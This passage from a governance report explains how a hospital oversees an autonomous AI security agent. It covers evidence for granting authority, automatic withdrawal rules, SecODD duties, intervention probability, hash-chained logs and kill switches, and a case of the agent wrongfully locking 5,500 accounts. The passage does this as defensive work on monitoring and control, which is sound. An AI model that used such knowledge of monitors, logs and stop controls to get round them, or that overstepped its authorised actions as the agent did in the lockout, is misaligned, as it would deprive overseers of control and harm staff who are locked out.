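The 3/n rule assumes independent cases. If 250 of the 300 came from the same stock-control program, the hospital would have learned mostly that the agent handles that program well. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for cases that come in groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is how alike the cases within a group are, from 0 to 1. For 300 cases in groups of ten, with ρ at 0.5, the effective number is 300 ÷ 5.5, or about 55. This raises the upper bound from 1% to about 5.5%. Staff won't know ρ exactly, but they can at least count distinct programs, users and kinds of attack as well as alerts.

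Old cases become weaker evidence because the agent or the hospital has changed since. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does not allow a promotion to rest on expired or inapplicable evidence, and treats results from a test environment as applying only to that environment. It also distinguishes competence at analysis from competence at acting, so the hospital needs the deliberate test isolations described earlier as well as a period in which the agent gives advice.

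### When to withdraw authority

An agent should lose authority faster than it gains it. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent's level drops automatically when its quality declines. The hospital also lowers its agent's level automatically when any of the events below occurs.

| Event | Immediate effect | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly contains a critical system | It loses all containment powers | An investigation, a new period of advice only and new signatures |
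| A rollback drill fails or takes too long | It loses that action | A successful drill |
| The vendor changes the model | It only advises | Replay of past cases, then a short live trial |
| The gap between groups passes the audit limit | It asks the operator before locking accounts in the worse-off group | Recalibration and a new audit |
| The change calendar or the log stops updating | It only advises | A working feed |
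| The record expires | It only advises | A review and new signatures |

A limit on mistakes needs to take into account how many the agent normally makes. Zeltser gives the example of reopening the decision after a phishing agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. If the agent normally made one mistake a quarter, chance alone would produce two or more in 26% of quarters, or about once a year. That may be fine for triggering a review, but it is too frequent for a suspension. The hospital's agent made 15 wrongful locks in the earlier month of invented data, so a limit of two would keep it permanently suspended. With a limit of 25, an unchanged agent would reach the limit in only about 1% of months.

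The row treats night and foreign logins differently because the agent has already lost the authority to lock those accounts on its own. It lost that authority because that month's gap between groups was far above the hospital's fourfold limit.

Automatic withdrawal is risky because an intruder who can provoke a few wrongful containments could make the agent lose its authority before the main attack, leaving one operator with all its pending decisions. The hospital therefore lets the agent keep short holding actions, such as an expiring block on an outside address, unless those actions caused the problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a waiting period before authority returns, to keep it from switching on and off repeatedly.

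Model updates are harder to manage. If the vendor changes the model every month and each change requires 300 new cases, the agent will never act alone. But delaying an update may leave a known fault in place. As a compromise, the hospital can keep investigated alerts, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for verified incidents, and test each new version on them overnight. If its decisions change on more than a few cases, the hospital repeats the full trial. A new detection rule might need only the overnight test, since the caps limit the damage it can do.

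### SecODD's duties and evidence

Kang and colleagues specify in more detail than Zeltser who must prove what. SecODD defines an authorised domain and gives each organisation a role, the authority that goes with it, duties, and evidence it must keep. The table summarises their three examples.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, through its SOC supervisor | Take over from the agent or suspend it | Write the authorised domain, approve high-impact actions, rehearse override and rollback | Versions of the domain, approval logs, drill records |
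| Vendor | Push safety updates, withdraw playbooks | Test the product within its stated limits, disclose known weaknesses, update on time | Model versions, test reports, update records |
| Outsourced SOC | Hold actions that await approval, start an incident report | Monitor within agreed times, preserve data, help investigators | Escalation logs, records of response times |

The duties grow with the agent's power. An agent that only advises needs ordinary AI governance. One that takes reversible actions needs a risk assessment, an override, logs, rehearsed rollback and safety updates. High-impact actions also require formal authorisation, independent testing, financial responsibility and reports to a registry.

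SecODD measures human oversight by intervention probability, which is the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time, given the agent's current control state and the time of day. Staff estimate it from records of how fast operators responded, whether the override worked and who was on call. By the earlier queueing formula, the hospital's operator would answer about 55% of requests within ten minutes if they arrived at 1.25 an hour. If the override command works 98% of the time, the intervention probability is about 54%. Kang and colleagues suggest a test that requires 95% of overrides to arrive within the time limit, which this operator would meet only if the limit were at least 38 minutes.

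This measure covers speed and access but not the operator's judgement. If she approves half of all false alarms, the chance that she stops a wrongful containment within ten minutes is about 27%.

Kang and colleagues then list seven conditions of due care, all of which an organisation must meet:

1. It has a dated version of the authorised domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and review them within a set time.
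3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and watched it in shadow mode.
4. Logs reveal any tampering.
5. Staff install safety updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. People can override the agent through more than one channel, and they rehearse rollback on a published schedule.
7. The organisation reports incidents to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this set a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", but they state that it is only a way to organise evidence of due care, not automatic legal immunity. Meeting it wouldn't discharge the statutory duties described earlier.

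### The mass lockout

The scheme applies most clearly to the case described earlier, in which a server's clock drifts after maintenance and the agent revokes everyone's access. Besides the missing cap, investigators find that the agent received no signal about the maintenance, had not been tested against clock drift, and alerted people only after acting. They suspend its high-impact authority. The SOC supervisor and the person in charge of the login system must both approve any later high-impact action on accounts. During maintenance or a clock fault, the agent either only advises or stops altogether.

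A formula guides how much of the responsibility falls on the customer:

L = α × (action outside the domain) + β × (1 − intervention probability) + γ × (due-care condition failed)

The first and last brackets are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the organisation or sector sets the weights. Kang and colleagues find that the first two terms are positive in this case. The third should probably be positive too, because a late escalation appears to break condition 2 and the missing test may break condition 3. L doesn't measure damages and has no term for the number of people harmed, so wrongly locking one account could score the same as wrongly locking 5,500.

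In this case, recovery counts as a success because a safe fallback existed. One operator would need 458 hours to unlock 5,500 accounts at the hospital, at five minutes each. Staff wouldn't discover this delay by restoring a single account in a drill, so they need to rehearse a bulk restore.

SecODD is still a proposal that has been assessed only on invented scenarios, and Kang and colleagues say its limits and weights need to be calibrated using records from working SOCs.

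### Logs and the stop control

None of this works if the agent, or an intruder who has taken it over, can rewrite the log, so the agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the entire chain, so the hospital sends the latest fingerprint every hour to a separate system that the agent's login can't reach. For high-impact agents, Kang and colleagues recommend sending evidence out through a one-way channel.

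The log needs to include the alert, the data the agent fetched, its score, the actions it considered, the commands it ran, any override, and the versions of the model, instructions and playbook. SecODD suggests a pass mark of 95% of the required items. With 20 items, a log could omit the operator's override and still pass, so the hospital treats a few items as compulsory. The log also holds personal data about staff, so access to it should be recorded too.

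CSET notes that an agent may act faster than people can review its actions. People can use the log to reconstruct a decision later, but only the stop control can end a mistake in progress. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government agencies, calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to stop the agent, each of which must reduce the agent's access.

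The hospital's operator can press a stop button in the security console or disable the agent's login from a separate computer. In a mass lockout, the agent might have locked her account too, so the hospital keeps an emergency account that the agent has no permission to change, with its password in a sealed envelope. Anyone in the SOC may stop the agent without approval, but only the accountable person may restart it. Containments stay in force after the agent is stopped. The console lists them, and the operator decides which ones to lift.

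### Dividing responsibility with the vendor and the SOC provider

If the hospital hired an outside company to run its SOC, a wrongful containment could have several causes. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent isolate hundreds of laptops, the hospital never set a cap, and the provider's operator ignores the first complaints. SecODD would attribute the unsafe update to the vendor and the missing cap to the hospital, and check the provider's escalation log against its agreed response times. These findings would help an investigation, but the contracts and the law determine who pays.

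Before signing a contract, the hospital should get the vendor to agree to give notice before it changes the model, let customers test the new version first, and export full logs in a usable form. It should also have the provider state how quickly its operators answer at night, how many other customers they are watching, and who reverses a mistaken containment. The hospital should keep the decision to isolate the patient-record server, because an outside operator may not know that surgery is under way. It therefore has to keep somebody on call to make that decision.

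### Notice, restoration and appeal

SecODD sets out duties for organisations but no procedure for the people those organisations lock out. At the hospital, the agent sends a text message as soon as it locks an account, because the owner can no longer read email. The message gives the time, a one-sentence reason and a telephone number. It contains no link, because intruders could imitate one.

The hospital gets people back to work before it establishes fault. The operator calls the pharmacist on the number in her personnel file and, if in doubt, asks her manager to confirm who she is. These checks take a few minutes, but without them an intruder could phone and ask for the account back. The hospital aims to restore a legitimate user's access within 15 minutes at any hour. If it can't, the user gets temporary access on a clean hospital computer, or a colleague takes over the user's urgent work.

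The pharmacist can then appeal, even if she is already back at work. Someone who took no part in the lock reviews the log within two working days and gives her a written answer. If the lock was wrong, that person adds it to the count of wrongful containments, corrects any absence or lost pay, and removes the false alert from her account's risk history, where it could make another lock more likely.

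A notice would occasionally warn a staff member who is under investigation. The accountable person may then shorten the explanation or delay it for a fixed time, but the log has to show who decided this and when the delay ends. If a containment affects a whole ward, the ward manager gets the notice and can appeal on behalf of everyone affected.

### What a small organisation can afford

A hypothetical clinic has 40 staff, one technician and an outsourced SOC. Nobody there is awake to answer a request at night, so it has more to gain from automatic containment than the hospital does, but it has much less evidence. If the agent proposes three laptop isolations a month, collecting 300 cases would take more than eight years, and investigating them at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

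The clinic can avoid most of this by automating only actions that need little evidence. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that document the authority the AI already holds. Writing them might take four hours, quarterly drills eight hours a year, and a monthly check of recent containments another 12. At $60 an hour, those 24 hours cost $1,440. If all 36 isolations a year were wrong, at $200 each, they would add $7,200, for a total of $8,640. The hospital puts the cost of an unstopped attack on a laptop at $20,000, so the arrangement would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack about every two years, and the clinic would find out fairly soon if it prevented none.

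A clinic that can't find two qualified approvers can't meet the full set of SecODD duties. It should therefore leave high-impact actions out of the agent's permissions and accept that a night-time attack on its main server may continue until somebody wakes up. The SOC provider could supply results from other customers, which are useful if they come from similar clinics and the same software version. Those results can't show how the agent's actions would affect the clinic's own night nurse, so the technician should lock her account once, by arrangement, and time how long she takes to get back in.
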